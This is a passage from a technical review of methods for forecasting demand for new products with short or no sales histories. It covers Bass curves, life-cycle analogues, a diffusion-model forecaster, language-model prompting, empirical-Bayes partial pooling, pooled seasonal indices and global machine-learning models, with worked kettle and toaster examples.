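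The table compares the curve above with one for a market twice as large, where $p$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.0514. Both curves have the same $mp$ and $q-p$.

| | Market of 100,000 | Market of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales at month 12 | 359 | 363 |
| Monthly sales at month 24 | 611 | 640 |
| Monthly sales at month 60 | 1,412 | 2,289 |
| Peak | Month 60 | Month 75 |

After two years the curves differ by less than 5 per cent, which ordinary noise in monthly sales would easily hide. A forecaster could fit either one and be wrong about the eventual market by a factor of two. The last term becomes large only as sales approach their peak, and by then the most important capacity decisions have been made. Fitting curves to many incomplete histories together can reduce the problem but requires data on other items.

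### Matching a new item to past life cycles

The Bass curve fixes the family of shapes in advance. Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves*, compared it with other families, using orders for about four million units of 170 Dell computer products over three and a half years. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve to each past product's orders.
2. Group products with similar curves.
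3. Find a representative curve for each group.
4. Assign the new product to a group and scale that group's curve to the new product's expected length of life and total.

Of the Bass curves, polynomials, triangles and trapezoids tested, fourth-order polynomials fitted past orders best. Triangles and trapezoids fitted almost as well and gave the best forecasts. Most products had only a short stable period between growth and decline. More than a fifth had none, so a triangle fitted them best.

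Triangles are also easy to discuss with managers. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) explains that a planner needs only the length of the product's life and the date and height of its peak. If total sales are already available, the height is twice the total divided by the length. A toaster that sells 600 units in 26 weeks therefore has a peak of 2 × 600/26, or about 46 a week. But if that peak comes at the end of week four, the triangle gives only 6 units in week one, compared with 36 from the analogues. A triangle that is adequate over the product's whole life can therefore still be badly wrong for the opening order.

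Hu and colleagues grouped the curves using a distance that depends on the gap between two curves and on whether they rise and fall together. The distance is about a quarter of the gap if the movements match perfectly and about 1.75 times the gap if they are opposite. They used four groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly. A new product has no curve to compare, so the forecaster has to infer its group from the past products it most resembles.

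In the paper's 2017 appendix, among 161 products with a recorded category, grouping by category reduced the scaled error by 3.4 per cent compared with using no groups, and grouping by curve reduced it by 5.0 per cent. For the 34 products that also had recorded features and forecasts from Dell, the reductions were only 0.5 per cent by category and 2.4 per cent by curve. Most of the accuracy therefore came from using a typical Dell life cycle rather than from grouping. Adjusting for the season did not improve the forecasts.

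The published reduction in mean absolute error is about 2 to 3 per cent relative to Dell's own forecasts. Earlier accounts of the work reported larger gains. Kellogg Insight gave about 9 per cent for an early version with 133 products, and another 2017 abstract gave 3 to 4 per cent. The published evaluation, which Hu and colleagues call conservative, is the one to rely on.

The source of the total also matters. Some comparisons in the appendix scale the curves to the product's actual orders, and another scales them to a forecast. Scaling to actual orders fairly tests the curves' shape, but it is impossible before launch.

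Groups of similar products can also serve as training data. Kayyali Elalem (2023) used them to fit regression-based time-series models and machine-learning models to new products, and generated artificial series because real ones were scarce.

### Generating many possible life cycles

A single representative curve doesn't show how differently similar products can turn out. The Conditional Diffusion Life-cycle Forecaster (CDLF), which Zhou and colleagues published in April 2026, instead generates many possible futures for each product.

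CDLF is a diffusion model in the machine-learning sense, which means a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real data in small steps, and the network learns to predict what was added. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Marketing researchers also call the Bass curve a diffusion model, because it describes how a product spreads through a population. Unlike the Bass curve, CDLF contains no assumption about innovators or imitators.

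The program takes three inputs: the product's static covariates, the life cycles of the past products with the most similar covariates, and the new product's own sales so far, if any. One neural network summarises the similar life cycles and another summarises the covariates. A third combines these summaries into a running state, from which the diffusion model generates a value for the next period. The program uses that value to update the state, then generates the next value, and continues to the end of the life cycle. Repeating this process (100 times in one of the studies) gives a range of complete sales paths. A planner can use these paths to estimate the chance that peak sales will exceed the available capacity, which separate forecasts for each week can't provide. As real sales arrive, they replace the generated values, and the model doesn't need retraining.

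Zhou and colleagues tested CDLF on weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, using each chip's generation, number of cores, clock speed and average price as covariates. The second study used daily counts of new "likes" for 12 language models on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing AI models. Its covariates were each model's organisation, its size and whether users had to accept terms before downloading it.

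The four baselines were:

- a Bass model
- TiGo-ETS, which combines life-cycle forecasts based on similar products
- a flexible Bayesian model of customer purchases
- a quantile regression forest, which is a set of decision trees that produces quantile forecasts

The table gives mean absolute errors. The Intel figures are in the paper's scaled units, and the Hugging Face figures are on a logarithmic scale.

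| Model | Intel, 1–8 weeks ahead | Intel, 9–16 weeks ahead | Hugging Face, 5 days after a 5-day history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 14.52 | 19.96 | 0.38 |
| TiGo-ETS | 17.16 | 23.61 | 0.45 |
| Quantile regression forest | 21.02 | 26.98 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian model | 26.78 | 33.81 | 0.52 |
| Bass model | 30.82 | 35.12 | 0.58 |

CDLF's errors were about 15 per cent lower than those of TiGo-ETS in all three columns. On the Intel data, its advantage was larger for the whole predicted distribution, with an average quantile loss 26 per cent lower at the shorter horizon and 21 per cent lower at the longer one. CDLF's error of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale means missing by a factor of about 1.46, compared with 1.57 for TiGo-ETS.

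None of these figures is for a forecast with no history. The Intel results pool forecasts from successive dates, and the Hugging Face results all follow five days of observations. Zhou and colleagues show a pre-launch forecast for one representative episode. As one would expect, it had a wider range and followed the turning points less closely than the forecast made after five days. This example does not establish how CDLF compares with the simpler methods when no sales exist.

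The results with a short history also need some caution. Zhou and colleagues divided each processor's sales by its own highest week, which nobody knows at launch. If the forecasts used the same scaling, the Intel comparison mainly tests the shape of the sales curve and leaves open the harder question of its level. Zhou and colleagues also lacked the customer records that the Bayesian baseline needs and had to approximate the size of its market.

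The Hugging Face study has only 24 episodes, each a spell of at least ten days on the site's list of trending models. A model can enter that list long after its release, and more than once, so an episode does not necessarily start at the model's release. The ten-day minimum also excludes models that trended only briefly.

Removing the similar life cycles raised the Hugging Face error from 0.38 to 0.43, while removing just the covariates raised it to 0.40. This suggests that past examples contributed more to the accuracy than the description of the model did, at least with such brief descriptions and five days of history.

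Before launch, CDLF predicted fewer likes and more uncertainty for models that required users to accept terms. However, all five such models came from Google or Meta, and neither company had an unrestricted model in the sample, so the effect of the terms cannot be separated from the effect of the company. A shop faces the same problem if every expensive kettle it has sold came from one brand.

### Asking a language model

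Item descriptions often contain more information than a few covariates can capture. In *MoTime*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled eight collections of time series with accompanying text, images or other data, and used six of them to test forecasts for items with no history. They drew 30 series from each of the six, 180 in all, covering Amazon reviews, film ratings, news articles, short videos and purchases from two Chinese shopping datasets.

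For each item, the system turned its description into a list of numbers and found the four other items whose descriptions were closest. It then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, the new item's description and the descriptions and recent histories of the other four. The histories covered only seven days, or six 20-minute intervals for news. The model had to return a list of forecast values and an explanation of no more than 50 words. The baseline was the plain average of the same four series, so the test measured what the language model added once the analogues were chosen.

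| Collection | GPT-4o-mini compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Almost the same at every horizon |
| Film ratings | Clearly better, especially at short horizons |
| News articles | Similar at first, slightly better at longer horizons |
| Taobao fashion purchases | Better on relative error in most cases, little difference in absolute terms |
| Tianchi purchases | Clearly better |
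| Short videos | Better on both measures |

The gains were clearest for film ratings, short videos and Tianchi purchases. Fewer than 5 per cent of daily values record any activity in the film and video collections, compared with about 53 per cent in Tianchi. The prompt may partly explain the gains. Every test began on the item's first day with any activity, and the language model's prompt stated that the first value was positive. The plain average did not use this information, and an average of four mostly empty series is often close to zero. This would fit the film results, where the advantage was greatest at short horizons, but the same hint made no difference for Amazon reviews.

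Hindsight is a risk here too, because the film ratings and Amazon reviews run up to 2023 and OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini on text from much of that period. The model may simply have learned which films became popular. A fair test would use items that appeared after the model's training data ended.

Using recent histories also limits the method. If the four analogues are established products, their last seven days do not show how they sold when they were new. A forecaster could instead give the model each analogue's first weeks and launch season. The baseline should then be the median or average of those launch histories, which is the calculation that gave 36 toasters.

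## Combining a short history with evidence from similar items

Once a new item has been on sale for a few weeks, the forecaster has two estimates of how fast it sells: the average of its own sales and the forecast from similar items. Suppose a kettle sells 2, 0 and 1 units in its first three weeks, while comparable kettles average 4 a week.

With no pooling, the forecaster uses only the kettle's own sales, three in three weeks, and expects 1 a week. That relies too heavily on a short history, because a kettle that really sells 2 a week still has a 15 per cent chance of selling three or fewer in that time. With complete pooling, the forecaster treats all the kettles as identical and expects 4 a week, but a kettle with that rate has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of selling so few. Partial pooling gives an estimate between 1 and 4, which moves towards the kettle's own average as its history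 grows.

The idea dates back to at least the 1960s. McGlothlin and Bean (1961), in *Application of the Bayes Technique to Spare-Parts Demand Prediction*, combined prior estimates with observed demand and weighted each by its expected accuracy. Feeney and Sherbrooke (1965), in *A System Approach to Base Stockage of Recoverable Items*, used data on every item in a supply system to improve the estimate for each one.

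### The weight on an item's own sales

Suppose the kettle's weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with rate $\lambda$, which is what happens when customers arrive independently and buy one each. The probability of observing sales $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is then proportional to

$$\lambda^{\sum y_t}e^{-n\lambda}$$

The rate differs between kettles. Suppose it follows a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$, which has mean $a/b$, variance $a/b^2$ and a density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. This distribution is the prior, and it represents what similar items reveal about the new one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

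$$\lambda^{a+\sum y_t-1}e^{-(b+n)\lambda}$$

The result is another gamma distribution, with shape $a+\sum y_t$ and rate $b+n$. As CRAN's *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate* puts the rule, the forecaster adds the total count to the shape and the number of observations to the rate. The new mean is a weighted average:

$$\frac{a+\sum y_t}{b+n} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\frac{a}{b}, \qquad w=\frac{n}{b+n}$$

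Here $\bar{y}$ is the item's own average and $w$ is its weight. If the prior for kettles is Gamma(8, 2), with a mean of 4 a week, the estimate for the new kettle is (8 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 2.2 a week. The weight on its own average is 3/5, or 0.6. The rate $b$ works like a number of weeks of sales, so this prior counts as much as two weeks of the kettle's own history.

The table shows how the estimate would change if the kettle's own average were 1 a week throughout.

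| Weeks of history | Weight on own average | Estimated weekly sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

A kettle with no sales in three weeks would get an estimated rate of 8/5, or 1.6 sales a week. Without pooling, the estimate would be zero, which would imply that future sales have zero probability.

The method also gives a full forecast distribution, the negative binomial, which is wider than a Poisson distribution because the rate is still uncertain. The kettle's expected sales over the next four weeks are 8.8. A Poisson forecast would also have a variance of 8.8, but the negative binomial's variance is 15.8 because an error in the rate affects all four weeks in the same direction. A shop that used the Poisson forecast would hold too little safety stock.

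*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) applies the same calculation to bookings on quiet airline routes. It replaces the number of periods with each route's total exposure, meaning its number of departures multiplied by a calendar effect that all routes share. A shop can do the same with seasonal factors. If the kettle's first three weeks fell in a season when kettles sell 30 per cent more than usual, they count as 3.9 ordinary weeks, and the estimate for an ordinary week drops from 2.2 to 11/5.9, or about 1.9.

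### How the spread between items sets the prior

The prior's rate $b$ equals its mean divided by its variance. If similar items sell at nearly the same rate, the variance is small, $b$ is large, and the group gets most of the weight. If their rates differ widely, the group is a poor guide and the item's own sales soon outweigh it. In the table, the group's mean stays at 4 and only the spread changes.

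| Variance of the items' true rates | Prior | Weight on own average after 3 weeks | Estimated weekly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gamma(32, 8) | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Gamma(8, 2) | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 8 | Gamma(2, 0.5) | 0.86 | 1.4 |

The forecaster has to estimate this spread from items whose true rates are unknown. Noise makes their average sales vary more than their true rates. Suppose many earlier kettles each have four weeks of sales, and their averages have a mean of 4 and a variance of 3. Poisson noise accounts for 1 of that variance (the mean of 4 divided by 4 weeks), so the true rates have a variance of about 2. That gives $b$ = 4/2 = 2 and $a$ = 8, the prior in the example. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data. Gudavadze uses a more precise version, which chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the sales of all the items together most likely.

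Small groups make the subtraction unreliable. If two thirds of the variance is real, as here, and the averages are roughly normally distributed, a group of four items has about a 20 per cent chance of showing less variance than expected from noise alone. For a group of ten, the chance is about 4 per cent. When this happens, the estimated spread is zero, and the method pulls every item all the way to the group's average.

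The prior matters only briefly for fast sellers. The 26-week sales of the three earlier toasters have a mean of 700 and a variance of 130,000. If the new toaster sells 20 in its first week, and toasters typically make 6 per cent of their 26-week sales in that week, its own sales imply a total of 20/0.06, or about 333. The formula gives that figure a weight of 0.92, so the estimate falls from 700 to about 364. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the 6 per cent share, since a true share of 4 per cent would imply a total of 500 instead of 333.

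### How much accuracy partial pooling adds

Gudavadze compared the three approaches on 400 simulated routes with 14 days of history each. The score was the average negative log of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so lower is better. With an average of 0.15 requests per unit of exposure, partial pooling scored 0.525, complete pooling 0.585 and no pooling 0.731. No pooling had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.304 against 0.316) because a forecast of zero is often exactly right when most days have no bookings. A gamma prior with arbitrary fixed values scored 0.530, so most of the gain over no pooling came from avoiding rates of zero, and learning the prior from the panel added only a little. The simulated data followed the model's own assumptions.

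Real demand is often lumpier than a Poisson process would produce. *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items* (2025) explains that research on spare parts uses both the Poisson process and the compound Poisson process, in which one order can be for several units. When Gudavadze simulated demand much more variable than a Poisson distribution allows, widening the forecasts to match improved the score from 0.552 to 0.529.

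In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) used real data from five public panels of intermittent demand with more than 19,000 series. Their model separately estimates the chance of any demand in a period and the amount when there is some. They shortened the histories and compared the average quantile loss with and without the shared prior.

When items had only six months of history, the shared prior reduced the loss by 11.8 per cent on RAF, 5.2 per cent on Auto and 2.3 per cent on Carparts, all panels of spare parts. With full histories, it reduced the loss by only about 1 per cent on RAF and Auto, and made forecasts 2.2 per cent worse on Carparts. Nearly all of the short-history gain on RAF and Auto came from better estimates of the chance of demand. On the M5 retail data, the prior barely helped even when items had just 28 days of history, because their own sales already had a weight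 above 0.8. The weight on an item's own sales is therefore a better guide than the length of its history to whether pooling will help.

Their model also discounts older observations, which suits items whose demand drifts. If each period counts 95 per cent as much as the next, even a long history has no more weight than 20 undiscounted periods. In the kettle example, the weight on the item's own sales would then never exceed 20/22, or 0.91, so the group would always have some influence.

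Finer groups helped very little. Bai and Chu estimated that even the correct grouping would improve accuracy by at most 0.6 per cent on four of the panels. On Carparts, the correct grouping could have improved accuracy by up to 2 per cent, but the groups their method found didn't improve it at all. A broad group with a realistic spread already allows for much of the difference between items, and splitting it leaves fewer items to estimate each prior from.

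### Pooled seasonal patterns

Forecasting a new item requires a seasonal pattern as well as a level, and the pattern can't be estimated reliably from the item's own sales in its first year. Kettle B's seasonal factors came from kettle A alone, so any random variation in A's sales directly affected B's forecast. Averaging seasonal factors over many kettles removes much of that noise.

*Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices* (Boylan, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to estimate a seasonal pattern from a group of similar items. Dalhart's method (1974) estimates a pattern for each item and takes a plain average. Withycombe's method (1989) estimates one pattern from the items' total sales, which gives large sellers more influence.

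A group pattern has less noise, but it may be wrong for a particular item. Boylan and colleagues work out the trade-off for items with a constant level, fixed seasonal effects and independent noise. With $r$ years of data and $q$ seasons a year, estimating item $i$'s own seasonal effect adds this much to its expected squared error:

$$\frac{q-1}{qr}\,\sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the item's noise. Using the average pattern of $m$ items adds

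$$\frac{q-1}{qr}\cdot\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{m^2} + d^2$$

where $d$ is the gap between the item's true seasonal effect and the group's average. The noise term shrinks as the group grows, but $d$ does not.

For ten items with two years of monthly data and noise with a standard deviation of 12 units, the group pattern is better than an item's own if the item's true effect in a given month is within 7.7 units of the group's. If one of the ten is much steadier, with a standard deviation of 4, the group pattern is better for that item only if the gap is below about 1.1 units. In the paper's terms, noisy series "borrow strength" from the group while steady ones "borrow weakness". A steady item can therefore contribute to the group pattern but be forecast with its own.

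The evidence generally favours pooling. In *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, Chen and Boylan (2008) found that group seasonal patterns gave better forecasts than individual ones. Boylan and colleagues obtained a further gain by choosing between the two for each item. They also cite Dekker and others, who improved on ordinary seasonal exponential smoothing at two wholesalers by estimating seasonal effects for a group and the level and trend for each item. *A state space model for exponential smoothing with group seasonality* (Ouwehand, Hyndman and colleagues, 2007) provides a statistical model for this method.

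### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model extends partial pooling to several parameters at once. Each item can have its own level, growth, seasonal effects and response to promotions. Each of these parameters has a distribution across the group, which serves the same purpose as the gamma prior. The model estimates the group distributions and the items' parameters together.

The amount of pooling then differs between parameters. After three weeks, the estimate of a kettle's sales level may depend mostly on its own sales, while the estimate of its December peak comes entirely from other kettles. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, developed such a model for slow-moving goods and spare parts, where a single series contains too little information about seasons or promotions. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*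 (2026) lists other applications, including household electricity demand and the winning entry in the forecasting track of the M6 competition.

These models can also allow for uncertainty in the group estimates, such as the 8 and the 2 that the kettle example treated as known. This uncertainty hardly matters in a large panel. When Bai and Chu replaced their quick estimates with a full Bayesian calculation, the average loss changed by less than 0.1 per cent. A shop with five earlier launches has much less certain group estimates, so the full calculation is more likely to be worth the extra computing time.

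### One life-cycle curve for many unfinished histories

Unlike levels and seasonal patterns, a product's life cycle does not repeat, and its early sales are a poor guide to how large or how late its peak will be. Earlier methods mostly compensated by using data from products whose life cycles had already ended. Goldsmith and Sachs, in work published in December 2025, instead combined the unfinished histories of car parts that were all still in use.

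Their model treats demand in month $t$ as Poisson with mean $S(t)-S(t-1)$, where $S(t)=mF(t)$ is the Bass curve for cumulative demand. For one part with $n$ months of history, the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} y_t\ln[S(t)-S(t-1)] - S(n)$$

A computer searches for the values of $p$, $q$ and $m$ that make this as large as possible. If $k$ parts share the same curve, their log-likelihoods add up:

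$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{n} y_{i,t}\ln[S(t)-S(t-1)] - kS(n)$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts $S(n)$ only once. Anyone who programs it that way will get the same $p$ and $q$ but a market size $k$ times too large.

Real parts sell in very different quantities, so Goldsmith and Sachs first divided each part's monthly demand by its total to date. They fitted one curve to all the rescaled histories and then multiplied each forecast by the part's own total. This pools the shape completely, so every part's predicted remaining demand is the same multiple of what it has sold so far, regardless of when its own history suggests demand will peak.

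They first tested the method on simulated ten-year histories, with 10,000 series for each combination of five curves and three market sizes. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) in forecasting the total demand left until month 120, for a market of 1,000 and the curve with $p=0.002$ and $q=0.0524$, which peaks at month 60. All the series fitted together came from the same curve.

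| Series fitted together | 48 months of history | 60 months | 72 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177.6% | 47.0% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 119.5% | 28.1% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 6.3% | 5.5% |

A year before the peak, a single series was nearly useless for forecasting. In the worst cases, the fitted curve did not peak within the ten years, so the forecast was far too high. Using fifty series with the same true curve almost solved the problem.

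### When pooling makes forecasts worse

In practice nobody knows which items share a curve, so Goldsmith and Sachs also fitted a single curve to five series that came from five different curves, with 60 months of history and a market of 1,000. The third column below gives the demand that each curve's parameters imply for the remaining 60 months, and the last three give the MAPE.

| Curve | Peak month | Remaining demand | Alone | Five of the same curve | One of each curve |
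|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 481 | 47.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| B | 60 | 463 | 51.2% | 18.9% | 27.3% |
| C | 60 | 431 | 47.4% | 21.3% | 33.0% |
| D | 30 | 301 | 30.4% | 13.4% | 81.4% |
| E | 90 | 593 | 98.3% | 63.2% | 22.4% |

For curve D, which peaks early, adding dissimilar series raised the error from 30.4 to 81.4 per cent. Judging from the reported errors, the shared curve forecast about 550 units for every series. That is reasonable for A, B and C, but D had only about 301 units left to sell. D's own history already included 30 months of decline, but four series that were still growing or had only just peaked outweighed that evidence in the shared curve. With fifty mixed series, ten from each curve, D's error was still 71.6 per cent, because a larger pool reduces noise but not the differences between items.

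Curve E shows the opposite effect. It had not peaked, so four more series like it added no information about the decline. The mixed group contained that information and cut the error to 22.4 per cent. Some of this improvement was luck, because E's remaining demand of 593 units happened to be close to the shared curve's forecast of about 550.

The timing of the peak mattered more than its height. Curves A, B and C peak in the same month at different heights, and pooling just those three improved the forecasts for all of them. Pooling D with C and E left D with an error of 69.2 per cent.

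Partial pooling limits this sort of damage but does not remove it. The weight $n/(b+n)$ depends on the length of an item's history, not on how unusual its sales are. A popular kettle that averages 20 sales a week for three weeks would get an estimate of (8 + 60)/5 = 13.6 from the Gamma(8, 2) prior, and a shop that relied on it would run out of stock. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026), which studies how economic series respond to shocks, describes the problem as "shrinking towards the wrong location". It addresses this with a mixture model, which uses the data to sort the series into groups and pulls each one towards its group's average.

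### The test on 175 car parts

Goldsmith and Sachs then used monthly demand from 2014 to 2022 for 175 parts from a car manufacturer. They hid the later years and forecast each part's total demand up to the end of 2022. The comparison included the ordinary Bass model, fitted to each part by least squares.

| MAPE | 48 months of history | 60 months | 72 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass curve, least squares, each part alone | 65.4% | 52.9% | 39.0% |
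| Poisson–Bass, each part alone | 58.3% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Poisson–Bass, all 175 parts together | 31.6% | 25.0% | 21.6% |

Switching to the Poisson likelihood helped a little, mainly with the shortest history. Pooling helped much more, reducing the error at 48 months from 58.3 to 31.6 per cent. With randomly chosen parts and 48 months of history, the error fell as the pool grew, from 47.2 per cent with two parts to 44.7 with ten, 35.1 with fifty and 32.1 with a hundred.

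At 48 months the pooled forecasts were also too high, by 28.2 per cent on average, compared with 13.7 per cent for parts fitted alone. Most of the error was overestimation, since the average bias was close to the MAPE of 31.6 per cent. A company that used these forecasts for a last-time buy, the final order for a part, would tend to buy too much. By 72 months the average bias was below 1 per cent.

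Grouping similar parts first, which might avoid curve D's problem, did little to reduce the error when Goldsmith and Sachs tried it. They used dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two series while allowing one to run faster than the other. The error fell from 31.6 to 31.1 per cent at 48 months, rose from 25.0 to 26.8 per cent at 60 months, and stayed the same at 72. At 48 months, 157 of the 175 parts fell into one group, so the fitted curve could hardly change for most of them. Smaller groups also lost some of the benefit of a large pool. A deeper problem is probably that parts that will peak at different times can look alike while all of them are still growing.

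The 175 parts were also unusually suitable for a shared curve. Goldsmith and Sachs chose only parts whose growth, maturity and decline were all visible within the nine years, so they could hide the later phases and check the forecasts against them. A forecaster with 48 months of data could not have known which parts would qualify. The forecaster's pool would also have included parts still growing after nine years, and the same multiple of past sales would have been too low for many of them.

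## Training one model on many series to forecast new ones

In partial pooling, the forecaster takes a few quantities from other items, such as an average rate or a seasonal pattern, and decides in advance how to combine them with an item's own sales. A global model is one function fitted to all the series, and it learns from those series how to combine the two.

### Turning a panel into training examples

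Any past week can serve as a practice forecast origin. For each item and week, the forecaster writes one row with the inputs known by then and the sales that followed. The last row below is for the new kettle that sold 2, 0 and 1 units in its first three weeks. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Category | Age in weeks | Sales last week | Average so far | Calendar week | Sales next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
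| Steel kettle | Kettles | 60 | 5 | 4.2 | 14 | 4 |
| Steel kettle | Kettles | 61 | 4 | 4.2 | 15 | 6 |
| Small toaster | Toasters | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 22 | 1 |
| New kettle | Kettles | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 30 | ? |

The model learns from thousands of rows like the first three how next week's sales depend on the other columns. The forecaster then applies the fitted function to the new kettle's row. The training data must include similar rows, but it need not include the kettle itself. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025), a paper on electricity demand, likewise explains that global models can forecast series with little or no data because they apply patterns from series with long histories.

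For the VN2 competition, Szabłowski built a table of this kind from 599 series of up to 157 weeks, which gives at most about 94,000 rows. Separate models then forecast sales one, two and three weeks ahead.

An input can also summarise other items. Garnier and Belletoile gave their model a seasonal pattern for each product's category, so that even a product with no sales had one. They scaled each product's weekly sales to add up to the fraction of the year it was on sale (0.25 for 13 weeks). They then averaged these figures by calendar week within each category and grouped categories with similar patterns to reduce noise. The method assumes that launches are spread evenly over the year. If most toasters launch in October, the average will mix the effect of the launch with that of the Christmas season.

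Their model reduced the mean absolute error by about 5 per cent overall compared with Cdiscount's established method. For products with ten weeks of history, it reduced the percentage error (MAPE) by 24 per cent, and the improvement was smaller for older products. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few products of each age and the test covered only 19 weeks around Christmas. The pattern is still plausible, because a method that treats each series separately benefits most from a longer history.

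### Item labels and static covariates

The table has a column for the item's name, and the forecaster has to decide whether the model may use it. The name helps with known items, because the model can learn, for example, that the steel kettle always sells better than its price and category suggest. A new item's name never occurred in training, so the model has learned nothing about it. Worse, the model may have come to depend on names for information it could have taken from recent sales.

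Neural networks usually turn each label into an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. In *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of embeddings on both known and unfamiliar series. On road traffic in Los Angeles, adding embeddings reduced a simple network's error on known series from 3.556 to 3.148. For unfamiliar series, they trained a network on three of four traffic data sets, reset the embeddings and forecast the fourth. They repeated this for each data set, with and without dropout, which randomly sets some of the embedding's numbers to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on them.

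| Data set left out | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 26.19 | 21.45 |
| PEMS04 | 29.23 | 26.13 |
| PEMS07 | 57.40 | 34.19 |
| PEMS08 | 25.41 | 21.04 |

Most of the difference between the errors with and without dropout disappeared once the network could fit new embeddings to the unfamiliar series. On PEMS03, fitting them to one day of data reduced the errors to 18.92 without dropout and 17.99 with it. With two weeks of data, the errors were 17.34 and 17.20. A retailer with weekly data would have to wait much longer for a comparable number of observations.

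A more drastic version hides the whole label. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system for choosing AI models, rather than a forecasting method. During training, the system randomly replaces labels with a shared "unknown" embedding, so it learns to handle new entries, which receive that same embedding. The same approach should work for forecasting new products.

The simplest solution is to replace labels with static covariates that new items share with old ones. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), an early neural global model from Amazon, used a broad product category such as "clothing" for retail sales and individual labels only for smaller data sets. Szabłowski used labels for items and shops because VN2 had a fixed list of both, but warns that they typically do not carry over to new ones. A category is less precise than a label, so relying on categories loses some accuracy on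 established items.

### Scaling a series with few observations

If one item sells 100 units a week and another sells 2, a model trained on raw sales will mostly fit the first, because the errors on that item are larger. Forecasters therefore usually divide each series by its average before training and multiply the forecasts by that average afterwards.

For a new item, the level is a rough estimate. If a kettle's true rate is 4 sales a week and its sales follow a Poisson distribution, its average weekly sales over three weeks have a standard deviation of 29 per cent of that rate. The error in the level carries over into every forecast unless the other inputs allow the model to correct it.

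Salinas and colleagues divide an item's sales by a scale equal to its average sales over the history window plus 1, which avoids division by zero. The scale depends on the length of the window. An item that has sold 12 a week since its launch eight weeks ago has a scale of 13 if the window starts at the launch, but only about 2.8 if the window also includes 44 weeks of zeros before it.

For very short histories, Szabłowski suggests adding information about the typical level of similar products or of the shop. The partial-pooling formula can do this gradually. With the Gamma(8, 2) prior for kettles, the new kettle's scale would be 4 before launch and 2.2 after its first three weeks.

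DeepAR also samples training examples in proportion to their scale, so a series with a scale of 100 appears 50 times as often as one with a scale of 2. That makes sense if high-selling products matter most, but it gives products that sell slowly at launch very little influence on the model.

### Inputs of different lengths, and age

Decision trees need the same columns in every row. A kettle that has been on sale for three weeks has no value for "sales a year ago", so the forecaster must leave that value blank, estimate it, or rely on inputs that exist at any age, such as average sales so far.

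Some neural networks avoid this problem. A recurrent network processes a series one period at a time and can stop after any number of periods. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) combines a recurrent network with a mechanism for weighting past periods. It also accepts static covariates and can work with no history.

Salinas and colleagues instead kept all histories the same length and let some training windows start before the item launched, to give the network examples of new series. They filled the missing weeks with zeros, although masking them would have been more cautious. They also gave the network each item's age, which can help it distinguish a recent launch from a long run of poor sales.

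Measuring an item's age from its first observation is misleading when the item is older than the records. If a shop's data begin in January 2023, a kettle launched in 2019 is treated as new that month. A model trained on many such rows would learn that new items sell like established ones. The forecaster should use the true launch date or, for items whose launch date is unknown, leave out the early rows.

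### Training on shortened histories

Even with suitable inputs, a model may come to depend on long histories, because most training rows come from established items. The forecaster can add training examples with short histories by hiding part of an older item's record. For example, a 100-week history yields 94 training windows, each with three weeks of input and a four-week horizon.

Only one of those 94 windows starts at the launch. The other 93 teach the model to forecast from three observations, but they contain no launch effects. The model needs many items to learn those effects, because each item has only one launch. A forecaster who expects a distinctive launch period should therefore give extra weight to the windows that start at launch.

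### A retail test on items kept out of training

In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (October 2026), Iyer and Dabbeeru tested how much accuracy a model loses on items missing from its training data. They used nine data sets from four retailers: Walmart's M5 data, the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, a set of breakfast products called Breakfast at the Frat, and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. Forecasts covered 28 days for daily data and eight weeks for weekly data.

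Iyer and Dabbeeru mainly compared LightGBM with a neural network they call a world model. The network compresses an item's recent sales and prices into a learned state, a list of numbers that describes the item's current situation. It then moves the state forward one period at a time, using the planned price and promotions, and calculates sales from each new state. The forecast is the item's recent sales level multiplied by a baseline factor and by the expected effect of any promotion. The network uses item labels only in this last calculation.

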